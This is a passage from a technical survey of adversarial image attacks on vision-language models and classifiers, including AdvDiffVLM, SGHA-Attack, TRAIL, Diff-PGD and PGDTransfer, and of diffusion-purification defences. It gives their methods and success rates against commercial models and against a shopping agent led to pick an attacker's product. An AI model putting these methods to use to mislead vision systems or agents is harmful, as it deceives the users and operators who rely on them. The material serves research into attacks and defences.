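The score of a noisy image $x_t$ is the gradient $\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)$, the direction in which a small change makes the image more probable. A diffusion model provides it almost for free, because the predicted noise points the opposite way:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t) \approx -\frac{\eta_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

To steer the image towards some content $c$, Bayes' rule adds one term:

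$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t \mid c) = \nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t) + \nabla_{x_t}\log p(c \mid x_t).$$

For an attack on a VLM, the added term should come from the victim, whose gradient is unavailable. Guo, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples for Vision-Language Models*, replace it with the similarity between the current image and a target picture $x_{\text{tar}}$, measured by $M$ surrogate encoders $E_i$:

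$$\text{score} = -\frac{\eta_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}} + s\,\nabla_{x_t}\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\,\mathrm{sim}\big(E_i(x_t),E_i(x_{\text{tar}})\big).$$

The first part pulls towards a natural image and the second towards the target, with strength $s$. With $\alpha_t = \bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}$, the next image is

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t + (1-\alpha_t)\,\text{score}}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}.$$

The signs here differ from those in the AdvDiffVLM paper. As printed, the paper's score equation would push the image away from the target, and its algorithm would add noise instead of removing it. The code presumably has the right signs, since the attack works.

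Guo, Pang and colleagues contrast this with AdvDiffuser, an earlier attack on classifiers that runs PGD on the noisy image between denoising steps. They argue that denoising removes much of the fine noise that PGD adds, whereas a change to the score becomes part of the generation. But the update is linear in the score, so changing the score also adds a gradient step to the image. In practice, AdvDiffVLM differs by taking a single, small step each time and clipping the gradient to a narrow range.

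The weights $w_i$ keep any one surrogate from dominating. If $S_i(t)$ is the similarity that surrogate $i$ measures at step $t$, then

$$w_i(t) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\exp\big(\tau S_j(t+1)/S_j(t+2)\big)}{M\exp\big(\tau S_i(t+1)/S_i(t+2)\big)}.$$

Step numbers count down during denoising, so $t+1$ is the previous step. A surrogate whose similarity has just risen quickly gets slightly less weight. At the default $\tau = 2$, a 5% rise gives a surrogate about 10% less weight than one whose similarity stayed the same. When Guo, Pang and colleagues added the same weighting to AdvDiffuser, its success on four VLMs rose by one to three points.

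Guidance alone tends to draw obvious pieces of the target in one part of the picture. To spread the changes out, AdvDiffVLM restores random patches of the original photograph at every step:

$$\hat x_t = m \odot x_t^{\text{orig}} + (1-m)\odot x_t.$$

Here $x_t^{\text{orig}}$ is the original photograph with the noise appropriate to step $t$, and the mask $m$ is 1 inside the restored patches. The attack chooses these patches at random, favouring the areas that matter most to a classifier according to a GradCAM heat map. It limits the heat map's range so that no area is fully protected or never restored. In a test with a single pass, the mask lowered the FID from 111.9 to 96.1 but slightly reduced transfer.

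AdvDiffVLM makes ten passes, each starting from the previous result. Each pass adds noise up to a fifth of the way along the diffusion chain and then denoises with guidance.

### The 2024 results

Guo, Pang and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and 1,000 captions from MS-COCO, and used Stable Diffusion to generate a target image for each caption. The surrogates were four CLIP image encoders. An attack succeeded if the victim model's description mentioned the main object of the target caption. The pixel attacks ran for 300 steps and could change each pixel value by at most 16 levels.

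| Attack | BLIP-2 | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA-1.5 | Img2LLM | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM on all four surrogates | 0.9% | 1.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 69 |
| SSA-CWA | 23.3% | 20.6% | 40.7% | 20.4% | 1,225 |
| SIA-CWA | 51.8% | 47.8% | 89.5% | 40.6% | 732 |
| AdvDiffuser | 10.4% | 9.6% | 27.4% | 14.8% | 602 |
| AdvDiffVLM | 66.7% | 58.6% | 91.2% | 43.8% | 139 |

AdvDiffVLM leads clearly on BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 and narrowly on the other two. It takes twice as long as plain MI-FGSM but is five to nine times faster than SIA-CWA and SSA-CWA, which average gradients over 20 transformed copies of the image at every step. Its lead depends on having several surrogates. With only one, a version of SIA brought the captions of BLIP-2 and LLaVA closer to the target than AdvDiffVLM did.

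AdvDiffVLM's images score slightly better than those of the pixel attacks on automatic measures of image quality. Their SSIM is 0.699, compared with 0.689 for SIA-CWA, and their LPIPS is 0.293, compared with 0.331. AdvDiffVLM has a much larger advantage after purification. When DiffPure cleaned the images first, AdvDiffVLM still succeeded on 10% to 18% of them across the four VLMs, while no other attack exceeded 4.2%.

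A smaller test used 100 images on four commercial models. AdvDiffVLM succeeded on 37% of the images with GPT-4V, 17% with Gemini, 26% with Copilot and 58% with ERNIE Bot. SIA-CWA's rates, in the same order, were 35%, 12%, 25% and 50%. With only 100 images, these differences could easily be due to chance. Guo, Pang and colleagues don't give exact model versions or test dates, but their paper first appeared in April 2024.

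### Later pixel attacks on VLMs

A year later, AdvDiffVLM did far worse in tests by other researchers. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), which introduced M-Attack, reports that AdvDiffVLM had success rates of 2% on GPT-4o, 1% on Gemini 2.0 and 0% on Claude 3.5. AnyAttack, a generator used alone, reached 42%, 48% and 23% in the same test.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SGHA-Attack*, compared AdvDiffVLM with a new pixel attack. SGHA-Attack uses a text-to-image model to generate pictures of the target caption, then keeps the five that a surrogate rates closest to the caption. It runs PGD to match the photograph to a weighted mix of these five pictures in the surrogate's final encoding and at three intermediate layers. Another term matches the image features to the caption's text features.

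Against the commercial models, the pixel attacks used three CLIP encoders as surrogates and 100 image–caption pairs. GPT-4 judged the answers. The typical change is the root-mean-square change, calculated from each attack's peak signal-to-noise ratio.

| Attack | Budget | Steps | Typical change | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 8 levels | 100 | 5 levels | 4% | 3% | 1% |
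| SGHA-Attack | 8 levels | 100 | 5 levels | 20% | 8% | 3% |
| AdvDiffVLM | none | – | 17 levels | 12% | 8% | 9% |
| M-Attack | 16 levels | 300 | 9 levels | 47% | 45% | 7% |
| SGHA-Attack | 16 levels | 300 | 9 levels | 79% | 67% | 26% |

With the larger budget, SGHA-Attack succeeds far more often than AdvDiffVLM on all three models, although it changes the image about half as much. With the budget of 8 levels, the two are roughly equal overall. Wang, Luo and colleagues identify the models only by name and give no test dates. Their paper appeared in February 2026, when all three models already had successors.

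The gap is wider on open VLMs, where SGHA-Attack had a budget of 8 levels. It succeeded on 94.7% of images with BLIP-2 and 73.4% with LLaVA-NeXT, compared with 32.9% and 5.8% for AdvDiffVLM. These figures probably overstate SGHA-Attack's advantage, so the commercial results are the fairer comparison. SGHA-Attack's settings include separate layer choices for two larger types of encoder, the same types that BLIP-2 and LLaVA contain, so the surrogate was apparently often close to the victim's encoder. MF-ii, a simpler attack that matches only the final encoding of one target picture, reached 82.8% on BLIP-2 but 0% on every commercial model.

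SGHA-Attack's speed advantage is also uncertain. On the same type of graphics card, it took 6.6 seconds per image and AdvDiffVLM took 60. But the 6.6 seconds cover 100 steps, apparently with one surrogate, and exclude the time for drawing the target pictures. The setting that clearly beats AdvDiffVLM uses three times as many steps and three surrogates. If the time grows in proportion, that would take about a minute, roughly as long as AdvDiffVLM.

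AdvDiffVLM does keep a larger share of its success after purification. On BLIP-2, DiffPure reduced AdvDiffVLM's success rate from 32.9% to 13.7%, MF-ii's from 82.8% to 7.1%, and SGHA-Attack's from 94.7% to 18.5%. Guided denoising may produce changes that are hard to remove by purification, but AdvDiffVLM's changes are also much larger than those of an attack limited to 8 levels.

*Adversarial-Guided Diffusion for Multimodal LLM Attacks* (2025) points out that AdvDiffVLM's images can contain visible content from the target, so some of the attack's successes may not be errors by the victim. It proposes adding the target's content only at selected denoising steps, and reports better image quality and higher success than AdvDiffVLM. None of these comparisons reports asking people what they saw in the altered images.

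### Steering the sampler or only drawing pictures

*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* classifies attacks by the diffusion model's role and separates those that guide a frozen model's sampling from those that use it only to render pictures. AdvDiffVLM guides the sampling, so the diffusion model shapes the adversarial image itself. SGHA-Attack uses a diffusion model to render target pictures before the optimisation starts, then optimises the adversarial image's pixels directly within an ordinary perturbation budget.

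Rendering is much more common than guiding the sampler or differentiating through it. Of the ten papers on VLMs in the survey, only AdvDiffVLM and an attack that perturbs Stable Diffusion's cross-attention do either. A general claim that "diffusion-based attacks" work well on VLMs is therefore mostly about attacks that don't use guided sampling.

Rendered pictures can still help a lot. In an ablation on LLaVA, matching only the caption's text encoding succeeded on 27.6% of images. Adding the final encodings of the five pictures raised this to 66.1%, and adding their intermediate features instead of the final encodings raised it to 92.9%. The full attack reached 96.4%, so most of the improvement doesn't require the diffusion model to alter the photograph.

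### Retraining the network for one photograph

Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, adapt the diffusion model to the photograph under attack, a procedure known as test-time adaptation. Let $R_\theta(x)$ be the image that Stable Diffusion produces after adding some noise to $x$ and denoising it. TRAIL adjusts the weights $\theta$ of the denoising network:

$$\min_\theta\; -\alpha\, J\big(f(R_\theta(x)),y\big) + \beta\,\frac{1}{N}\|R_\theta(x)-x\|_2^2.$$

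The first term rewards an image that the surrogate classifier misclassifies. The second keeps the image close to the original. It is the mean squared pixel difference between the two images, where $N$ is the number of pixels, although Xue and colleagues describe it as a perceptual constraint.

The attack updates only the denoising network and keeps the autoencoder and the surrogate fixed. It makes 100 updates with a small learning rate, and adds only 8 of the chain's 80 steps of noise. To save memory, each update uses a shortcut similar to the one in Dual-Flow's training. The attack denoises to a randomly chosen step without tracking gradients for the weights, jumps from there to an estimate of the finished image, and computes the loss on that estimate, so the weight gradient passes through the denoising network only once.

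TRAIL also steers the sampling at every denoising step, both during the updates and in the final generation. It estimates the finished image, computes the same loss and shifts the latent along the gradient. Xue and colleagues do not report results for retraining alone or steering alone.

### Does matching real images help transfer?

Xue and colleagues motivate TRAIL with an argument about probability. A targeted attack on a surrogate $p_\phi$, with a penalty on the size of the perturbation, solves

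$$\min_\delta\; -\log p_\phi(y_{\text{tar}}\mid x+\delta) + \lambda\|\delta\|.$$

The penalty equals $-\log e^{-\lambda\|\delta\|}$, so the attack treats smaller perturbations as more likely, whatever they look like. The penalty doesn't favour patterns found in real images, and the attack depends entirely on the surrogate's features. A generative model would replace the penalty with a preference for realistic content, which should also affect other classifiers.

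TRAIL argues that a pretrained model is not quite suited to this either, because it has learned to produce ordinary photographs. Earlier theoretical work suggests that transferable perturbations contain a dense mixture of features that robust classifiers use. TRAIL retrains the model to shift it towards photographs with such features added.

The argument is reasonable, but the loss measures only misclassification and pixel difference, not realism or robust features. The 100 updates against one surrogate could just as well fit the network to that surrogate's quirks. The obvious control would be guidance without retraining, using the same number of gradients.

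The transfer results themselves are good. Xue and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and averaged the success rates on seven unseen classifiers:

| Surrogate | NCF | ACA | DiffAttack | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 46.9% | 58.1% | 62.3% | 75.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 48.9% | 63.3% | 67.3% | 75.1% |
| ViT-B/32 | 45.4% | 61.1% | 61.7% | 65.8% |
| Swin-B | 45.3% | 63.4% | 55.5% | 63.9% |

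The classifiers already misclassify about 10% of the unaltered photographs, and these errors count as successes. TRAIL has the highest average success rate with every surrogate, but with Swin-B it leads ACA by only half a point. On ViT-B/32, ACA beats TRAIL with all three other surrogates, for example by 59.3% to 48.4% with ResNet-50. This would be surprising if TRAIL's images contained features that all classifiers share.

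The comparison includes only unrestricted attacks. OPS, the pixel attack that led the 2026 benchmark, had an average success rate of 96.5% when transferred from a ResNet-50 to a different set of undefended models, so TRAIL is probably well behind the best pixel attacks.

TRAIL may also owe some of its lead to changing the image more. Adding more noise before denoising raised its success and lowered the SSIM, which was roughly 0.50 to 0.64 for 2 to 10 steps of noise. Xue and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far the denoised latent can move, and that limit also grows with the noise. They give no SSIM for DiffAttack or ACA, so it is unclear whether TRAIL transfers better at the same distortion.

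TRAIL can be roughly compared with the score-based attack in *ScoreAdv* (2025), which changes its images less. That attack, apparently transferred from ResNet-50, fooled Inception-v3 on 46.7% of images and a ViT on 40.1%, with an SSIM of 0.832. TI-FGSM, a pixel attack from 2019, reached 32.5% and 25.9% with an SSIM of 0.716. TRAIL's rates from ResNet-50 were 78.0% on Inception-v3 and 48.4% on ViT-B/32, so its lead over ScoreAdv on transformers may be fairly small given the extra distortion.

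With MobileNetV2 as the surrogate, TRAIL averaged 63.6% against ten defences, compared with 57.8% for DiffAttack and 56.2% for ACA. Its highest score was 77.4%, against DiffPure. But even the weakest attack in the test, a simple colour change, scored 55.3% there, so the purifier itself probably causes many of the errors.

Xue and colleagues also tested TRAIL on two larger models. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, TRAIL made a CLIP model mislabel 70.4% of images, compared with 30.6% of the unaltered photographs. LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answered no for 25.1% of images when asked whether each showed its correct class, compared with 6.9% before the attack. AdvDiffVLM had a 91.2% success rate against LLaVA-1.5 with a harder, targeted goal. Its surrogates were CLIP encoders closely related to the one inside LLaVA, which probably affected the success rate more than the choice between steering and retraining.

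### Gradients per image and the next photograph

AdvDiffVLM optimises the path from noise to image and leaves the diffusion model unchanged. Guo, Pang and colleagues count about 200 guided steps per image, although running a fifth of their 200-step chain ten times would take 400. Each step needs a gradient from each of the four surrogates, which makes 800 encoder gradients per image by their count. The surrogates evaluate the current noisy image directly, so the gradients don't have to pass through the denoising network.

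TRAIL's gradients do pass through the denoising network. If the random stopping point is equally likely to be any of the eight denoising steps, the 100 updates include about 350 guidance gradients as well as 100 weight gradients. With the final generation, the total is about 460 backward passes through the network, roughly three times DiffAttack's 150. Xue and colleagues say that TRAIL takes no longer than other diffusion-based attacks but give no times. Their claim is plausible for ACA but less so for DiffAttack, which is much faster.

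Both attacks repeat most of their work for each new photograph. AdvDiffVLM can reuse the encodings of a target picture but must run all the guided steps again. TRAIL, as described, returns to the pretrained weights and makes another 100 updates. Dual-Flow avoids this repetition by fine-tuning its network once, before any attack.

An intermediate option would be to start each adaptation from weights TRAIL had already adapted to other photographs. A few updates might then be enough if much of what the network learns is common to most images. Xue and colleagues do not report how well weights adapted to one photograph work on another.

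## Diff-PGD and PGDTransfer, optimisation through a diffusion purifier

AdvDiffVLM and TRAIL use a diffusion model to generate the adversarial image. Diff-PGD and PGDTransfer instead perturb pixels within a fixed budget, but they compute the gradient through a diffusion model placed between the image and the classifier, to find a perturbation that survives purification. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with a budget of only 4 levels, PGDTransfer fooled a ResNet-50 behind the purifier DiffPure on 63.6% of images, compared with 6.0% for plain PGD. The attack did not use DiffPure, but it did use the ResNet-50's weights, and there is much less evidence that such perturbations also transfer to other classifiers.

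### How DiffPure removes a perturbation

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds noise to the input image up to a chosen step $t^*$ of the diffusion process, then removes it with a pretrained diffusion model. An ordinary classifier can then label the result without being retrained.

On ImageNet, $t^*$ is 15% of the way along the chain. With the usual noise schedule, the noise at that point is roughly 65 levels per pixel value relative to the image, while the perturbations in that test were at most 4 levels. The denoiser has to replace the lost fine detail with what natural images usually contain. A perturbation made without accounting for the purifier is typically a faint pattern that depends on exact pixel values, so the denoiser restores very little of it.

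Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and adversarial images can only get closer as the noise increases. The theorem does not establish how much noise is enough for a given perturbation, and too much noise destroys the image content needed for classification.

In the tests by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, the ResNet-50 behind DiffPure misclassified 4.8% of unaltered photographs and 6.0% of those attacked with plain PGD, so purification removed almost all of the attack's effect. Purification is less effective against transfer attacks on VLMs. In *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), DiffPure lowered an attack's average success from 43.25% to 25.83%. LTA, which does not optimise through a purifier, also kept much of its success against DiffPure, though it used larger perturbations.

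An attacker who knows about the purifier can try to differentiate through it, but this takes a lot of memory. For one 2 GB diffusion model, tracking gradients through just five denoising steps takes up to 25 GB, according to *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025). Nie and colleagues kept memory constant by solving a second equation for the gradient, but this does not save time.

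The purifier is also random, so each pass gives a different image and gradient. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images, DiffPure kept 70.6% accuracy under attack with random denoising and 39.9% with deterministic denoising, so much of its measured robustness depends on randomness.

Approximating the gradient takes less compute but can fail completely. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack that used a stand-in network for the gradient did about as well as random noise. An attack that used full gradients through a weaker, nine-step purifier reduced worst-case accuracy to 14.1%. It took two days on two A100 graphics cards to attack 64 images.

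### Diff-PGD

In *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*, Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023) made the purifier part of every PGD step. The update is the same as in ordinary PGD, except that the loss is $J(f(P(x)),\,y)$, where $P$ adds a little noise to the image and then denoises it.

In the main setting, the attack runs for ten rounds. Each round adds noise to the image up to the third of 50 diffusion steps, then denoises it through those three steps. The classifier evaluates the denoised image, and the gradient flows back through the classifier and the denoising to the input pixels. The attack then moves each pixel value by 2 levels and keeps it within 16 levels of its original value. A pattern that the denoiser removes barely changes the loss, so the gradient favours patterns that survive denoising.

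Diff-PGD produces two images, a perturbed image and a cleaned version of it. The perturbed image stays within the budget and is harder to purify. The cleaned version looks more natural but may exceed the budget.

The attacks in the test below used a ResNet-50, and a purifier then cleaned the attacked images before classification. The purifier added noise up to step 5 of 50, compared with step 2 during the attack.

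| Attack image | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 | WideResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 35% | 18% | 26% | 20% | 17% |
| Diff-PGD, perturbed image | 88% | 38% | 36% | 32% | 28% |
| Diff-PGD, cleaned image | 72% | 36% | 37% | 36% | 36% |

Optimising through the denoiser raises attack success by 53 points on the classifier under attack and by 10 to 20 points on the other four. Part of the success on those four is probably the classifiers' ordinary error, since plain PGD does best on ResNet-18, the weakest of them.

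Without a purifier, both Diff-PGD images transferred better than PGD's to the same four networks, at budgets of 8, 16 and 32 levels. The result was encouraging in 2023, but all four networks are closely related to the surrogate, and PGD without momentum was already a weak baseline for transfer.

Xue, Araujo and colleagues showed 87 people clean, PGD and Diff-PGD versions of ten photographs and asked which looked realistic. Participants chose the Diff-PGD versions more often than the PGD versions. This supports the claim that Diff-PGD's changes are harder to see, though ten photographs is a small sample.

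The attack took about 10 seconds per image and 20 GB of memory. A faster version treated the derivative of the denoising as a constant, the same kind of shortcut as in ACA, and needed 5 seconds and 4 GB. It still fooled the ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images, but that test did not measure success when a stronger purifier processes the images first, a case where the shortcut matters a great deal.

### PGDTransfer

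PGDTransfer is essentially Diff-PGD with gradients averaged over several random passes. Its surrogate purifier, $P_s$, comes from Lee and Kim (2023), who examined how to attack such defences in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*. It adds 150 of 1,000 steps' worth of noise and removes it in three deterministic DDIM steps. The attack maximises

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J\big(f(P_s(x';\omega_k)),\,y\big),$$

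where $\omega_k$ is the random noise of pass $k$. It uses five passes for each of 40 gradient steps, moves each pixel value by one level at a time and keeps the image with the highest loss.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues used 500 photographs and a budget of 4 levels. They kept the same ResNet-50 throughout and changed only the defence in front of it. Their comparison includes *DiffAttack* (2023), by Kang, Song and Li, which attacks purifiers and is unrelated to the latent attack of the same name and year. The approximate-gradient attack below uses the same surrogate and number of passes as PGDTransfer but ignores the purifier in the backward pass.

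| Defence | No attack | PGD | Approximate gradient | Diff-PGD | DiffAttack on purifiers | PGDTransfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 100.0% | 88.8% | 69.0% | 81.6% | 87.6% |
| Mean filter | 13.0% | 31.4% | 77.6% | 86.6% | 92.4% | 94.2% |
| Gaussian noise and blur | 11.0% | 32.8% | 81.8% | 88.0% | 94.2% | 96.2% |
| JPEG compression | 10.6% | 19.4% | 54.2% | 67.4% | 78.4% | 82.2% |
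| DiffPure | 4.8% | 6.0% | 15.8% | 49.0% | 60.0% | 63.6% |
| MimicDiffusion | 7.6% | 24.8% | 48.6% | 64.2% | 77.0% | 80.8% |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6% | 5.0% | 15.8% | 44.2% | 54.6% | 58.0% |
| DCDefense | 4.4% | 6.0% | 22.6% | 50.6% | 65.6% | 69.6% |
| SSNI | 2.2% | 6.2% | 64.0% | 75.0% | 87.0% | 91.2% |

PGDTransfer averages 72.6% against the last five defences, all diffusion purifiers. The published average of 80.4% also covers the filters, JPEG and the undefended classifier. The attack's success rates seem to include ordinary classification mistakes. Wang, Zheng and colleagues say that every system classified the photographs correctly beforehand, but even a deterministic defence such as JPEG misclassifies 10.6% of them without an attack.

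Using the true gradient raises success against DiffPure from 15.8% to 63.6% with the same surrogate, budget and number of passes. PGDTransfer leads the purifier version of DiffAttack by only about four points, so its simpler loss is at least as good, but most of its success rate was already achievable with DiffAttack in 2023.

With a budget of 16 levels, targeted PGDTransfer produced the chosen wrong class behind DiffPure on 66.0% of images, while plain PGD never did. General damage to the picture can't explain these targeted successes. The untargeted version with the same budget succeeded every time against every defence.

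### Random passes and denoising steps

Wang, Zheng and colleagues varied the number of random passes and the number of denoising steps in the surrogate:

| Random passes | Denoising steps | No defence | Mean filter | JPEG | DiffPure | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 69.0% | 86.6% | 67.4% | 49.0% | 2.2 |
| 5 | 3 | 87.6% | 94.2% | 82.2% | 63.6% | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3 | 89.2% | 95.4% | 84.8% | 67.4% | 21.4 |
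| 5 | 1 | 67.4% | 93.2% | 77.4% | 57.6% | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2 | 81.8% | 94.0% | 80.2% | 63.0% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 91.0% | 94.8% | 82.6% | 64.0% | 10.4 |

Going from one pass to five adds almost 15 points against DiffPure and takes hardly any more time, because the passes run in parallel. Ten passes don't fit in memory together, so the attack takes nine times as long and gains another four points.

Against DiffPure, two denoising steps work nearly as well as five. The third step mainly helps against the undefended classifier. A likely reason is that very short denoising gives a blurry image, so the attack is partly optimised to fool the classifier on blurry images, while the undefended classifier receives a sharp one.

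Even with the default settings, a test set of 1,000 images would take about 38 hours.

### Transfer across purifiers and across classifiers

The PGDTransfer results show that attacks can transfer across purifiers when the classifier is known. Transfer depends heavily on the choice of surrogate purifier. Replacing the diffusion surrogate with a mean filter cut success against DiffPure from 63.6% to 7.4%, although the attack fooled the filtered classifier every time. A perturbation that survives strong purification usually survives a filter too, but the reverse is not true.

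Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue from this that sharing a classifier does not guarantee transfer. They are right, but this doesn't show that the attack would work without the shared classifier. In a separate test without purifiers, plain PGD from the ResNet-50 fooled three other architectures on an average of 2.8% of images at 4 levels, and OPS, the best transfer attack they tried, fooled them on 14.3%. The Diff-PGD results also suggest that the shared classifier matters, since the gain was far smaller on new classifiers than on the known one.

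A shared generative model does not fully explain the transfer across purifiers either, because PGDTransfer is most successful against the filters, which contain no generative model. Wang, Zheng and colleagues instead attribute the transfer to purifiers leaving the same parts of an image sensitive. To measure this, they added random noise to an image, labelled each pixel of the purified output by how it responded, and compared the resulting maps for different purifiers. The similarity was positive for every pair. But two unrelated maps can also score well above zero if most pixels in both have the same label, so the scores are weak evidence without a comparison against shuffled maps.

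*PureProof* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes both the purifier and the victim model. Its attack on vision-language models adds a random amount of noise to the image, then has a diffusion model estimate the clean image in a single step, which avoids differentiating through a long denoising chain. The attack moves the estimate's encoding towards that of a target picture. It then adds fresh noise to the estimate and matches the noisy version to the target as well, which steadies the gradients.

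Against DiffPure, PureProof reached a CLIP-based similarity score of 0.598 on LLaVA-1.5 and 0.449 on Qwen3-VL. An adapted attack that differentiated through the full purification reached 0.504 and 0.363. Cao and colleagues also tested two other purifiers, GDMP and LM. DiffPure and GDMP used the same pretrained diffusion model, while LM used a different one. PureProof beat the adapted attack against all three and scored highest against LM, so transfer between purifiers does not seem to require a shared diffusion model.

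The amount of noise may also matter. PureProof's results stopped improving once its noise reached 150 steps, the setting DiffPure uses. PGDTransfer's surrogate also used 150 steps, as did four of the five diffusion purifiers it was tested against. The fifth, MimicDiffusion, used 1,000 steps, and PGDTransfer still succeeded against it on 80.8% of images, so the surrogate does not have to match the defence's setting. But MimicDiffusion was the weakest of the five against plain PGD, so it is a fairly easy test of such a mismatch.

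### Consequences for defenders

Wang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that keeping a purifier secret gives little protection if attackers can use a public one instead. Switching at random between purifiers would not help much either, because one image can defeat most of them. They recommend designing defences with different weaknesses and testing them with attacks made against other defences. These conclusions are reasonable for a purifier in front of a public classifier, but less clearly so for a service that also keeps its classifier private.

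Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, found more protection in a different setting. An agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B chose one of five products on a rendered web page, and the attacker altered the photograph of a wrong product by up to 64 levels. The undefended agent picked the attacker's product on 43 of 60 pages. The table gives the accuracy that remained with a defence in place:

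| Defence | Accuracy lost on clean pages | Attacker unaware of defence | Attacker optimising through defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Diffusion, uniform noise | 4.0 points | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| DC-4 | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC-4 with more noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

DC-4 is a fast version of DCDefense, which adds extra noise to the regions of an image that an attention map marks as important. Optimising the attack through DC-4 lowers the agent's accuracy by 30 points, but the agent is still far more accurate than it is with JPEG. Lin and colleagues point out that the accuracies in the last column are upper limits. When they ran the attack for longer on 20 of the pages, accuracy fell from 95% to 80% with uniform noise, but only from 97.5% to 95% with DC-4.

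PGDTransfer had succeeded on 69.6% of images against DCDefense with a much smaller budget, and without using that purifier. But its task was easier, because it could alter the whole image and accept any wrong class, while the attack on the agent had to make the agent choose one particular product by changing one photograph. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also appear to have run DCDefense at half the noise levels that Lin and colleagues give as its official ImageNet settings. This could matter a lot, judging by the last two rows of the table, where more noise raised accuracy under attack by 23 points and lowered accuracy on clean pages by about two.

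## How to compare strength, cost and generalisation fairly

Training SPARK's generator took about as much computation as 230,000 full gradient attacks, so whether SPARK saves computation depends on how many images are attacked and who does the training. Success rates also depend heavily on test conditions. In two re-tests of published attacks, changing the running time or the victim models reversed some rankings.

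### The break-even number of images

Suppose an ordinary attack needs $S$ gradient steps per image, and each step takes $c$ units of computation. A trained warm start takes $T$ for training. Each image then takes $g$ for generating the starting perturbation and $sc$ for the $s$ steps that follow. For $n$ images, the totals are

$$C_{\text{plain}} = nSc, \qquad C_{\text{warm}} = T + n(g + sc),$$

and they are equal when

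$$n^* = \frac{T}{(S-s)c - g}.$$

The plain attack takes less computation when there are fewer than $n^*$ images. If running the generator takes at least as much computation as the steps it saves, the plain attack takes less for any number of images. The comparison makes sense only if both attacks reach about the same success rate.

On familiar classes, 50 steps of PRAFAttack starting from SPARK's output do slightly better than 300 starting from random noise. The 300 steps take 57.0 TFLOPs, or 0.19 each, and running the generator takes 0.373, so the warm start saves 250 × 0.19 − 0.373 ≈ 47.1 TFLOPs per image. Shahgir and colleagues measured 13.1 million TFLOPs for training the generator, close to their theoretical estimate of 12.9 million (8.192 million training samples at 1.572 TFLOPs each).

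Training the generator takes 13.1 million TFLOPs. Dividing that by 47.1 TFLOPs per image gives about 278,000 images, more than five times the size of ImageNet's validation set. In a study of 1,000 images, training would add 13,100 TFLOPs per image, compared with 57.0 for the whole plain attack. These figures exclude the ten or so other generators that Shahgir and colleagues trained for their ablations.

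The result depends heavily on which attacks are compared:

| Comparison | TFLOPs saved per image | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steps from SPARK or 300 from noise, three encoders | 47.1 | 278,000 images |
| 300 steps from SPARK or 600 from noise, three encoders | 56.6 | 231,000 images |
| 100 steps from SPARK or 300 from noise, five encoders | 595 | 22,000 images |
| SPARK alone or 300 steps of M-Attack-V2 | 1,366 | 9,600 images |

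The second row is the safest of the three-encoder comparisons, because the two attacks also reach similar success rates on unseen classes and ObjectNet. Shahgir and colleagues report only the figure of 22,000. That figure is much lower because a gradient step with five encoders takes 16 times as much computation, while SPARK works with all five without retraining. The last row is misleading because M-Attack-V2 takes 24 times as much computation as PRAFAttack and succeeds less often, which makes it a poor baseline for comparing computation.

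A new perturbation budget requires retraining, since the generator trained for 16 levels hardly works at 8, at least when its output is used without further optimisation. Evaluating at $m$ budgets therefore requires $mT$ of training, and the number of attacks needed to break even grows in proportion. At 8 levels, 300 steps from the retrained SPARK average 23.3% success over the three test sets, close to the 23.4% for 600 steps from noise, so the saving is again about 300 steps. Covering both budgets raises the break-even point from 231,000 attacks to about 463,000. The plain attack needs no preparation for a new budget.

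TREMBA trains a generator so that each attack needs fewer queries, and its break-even point depends on the prices of training and queries. At the $0.001 per query that Na and colleagues give, a targeted TREMBA attack on a ResNet-34 saves about $5 in queries per image compared with Trans-P-RGF. If training the generator cost $100, the savings would cover that cost after about 20 images, though each new target class would require another generator.

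### Hybrids on pretrained models

An attacker who uses Stable Diffusion pays nothing for training, so $T$ is zero, but each step usually takes more computation than a plain one. If the hybrid needs $s'$ steps at a cost of $c'$ each, it takes less computation than the plain attack only when

$$s'c' < Sc.$$

The hybrid either takes less compute from the first image or never does, so the number of images no longer affects the comparison. In *Latent Transfer Attack*'s timing test, LTA was 72 times slower than the pixel attack GI-FGSM, and DiffAttack was 129 times slower.

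Shahgir and colleagues have released SPARK's weights, so $T$ is now zero for anyone attacking at 16 levels. Unlike LTA, SPARK doesn't change the amount of computation per gradient step, so it saves computation from the first image. A fair report would give the computation required with and without training.

### Running the baselines long enough

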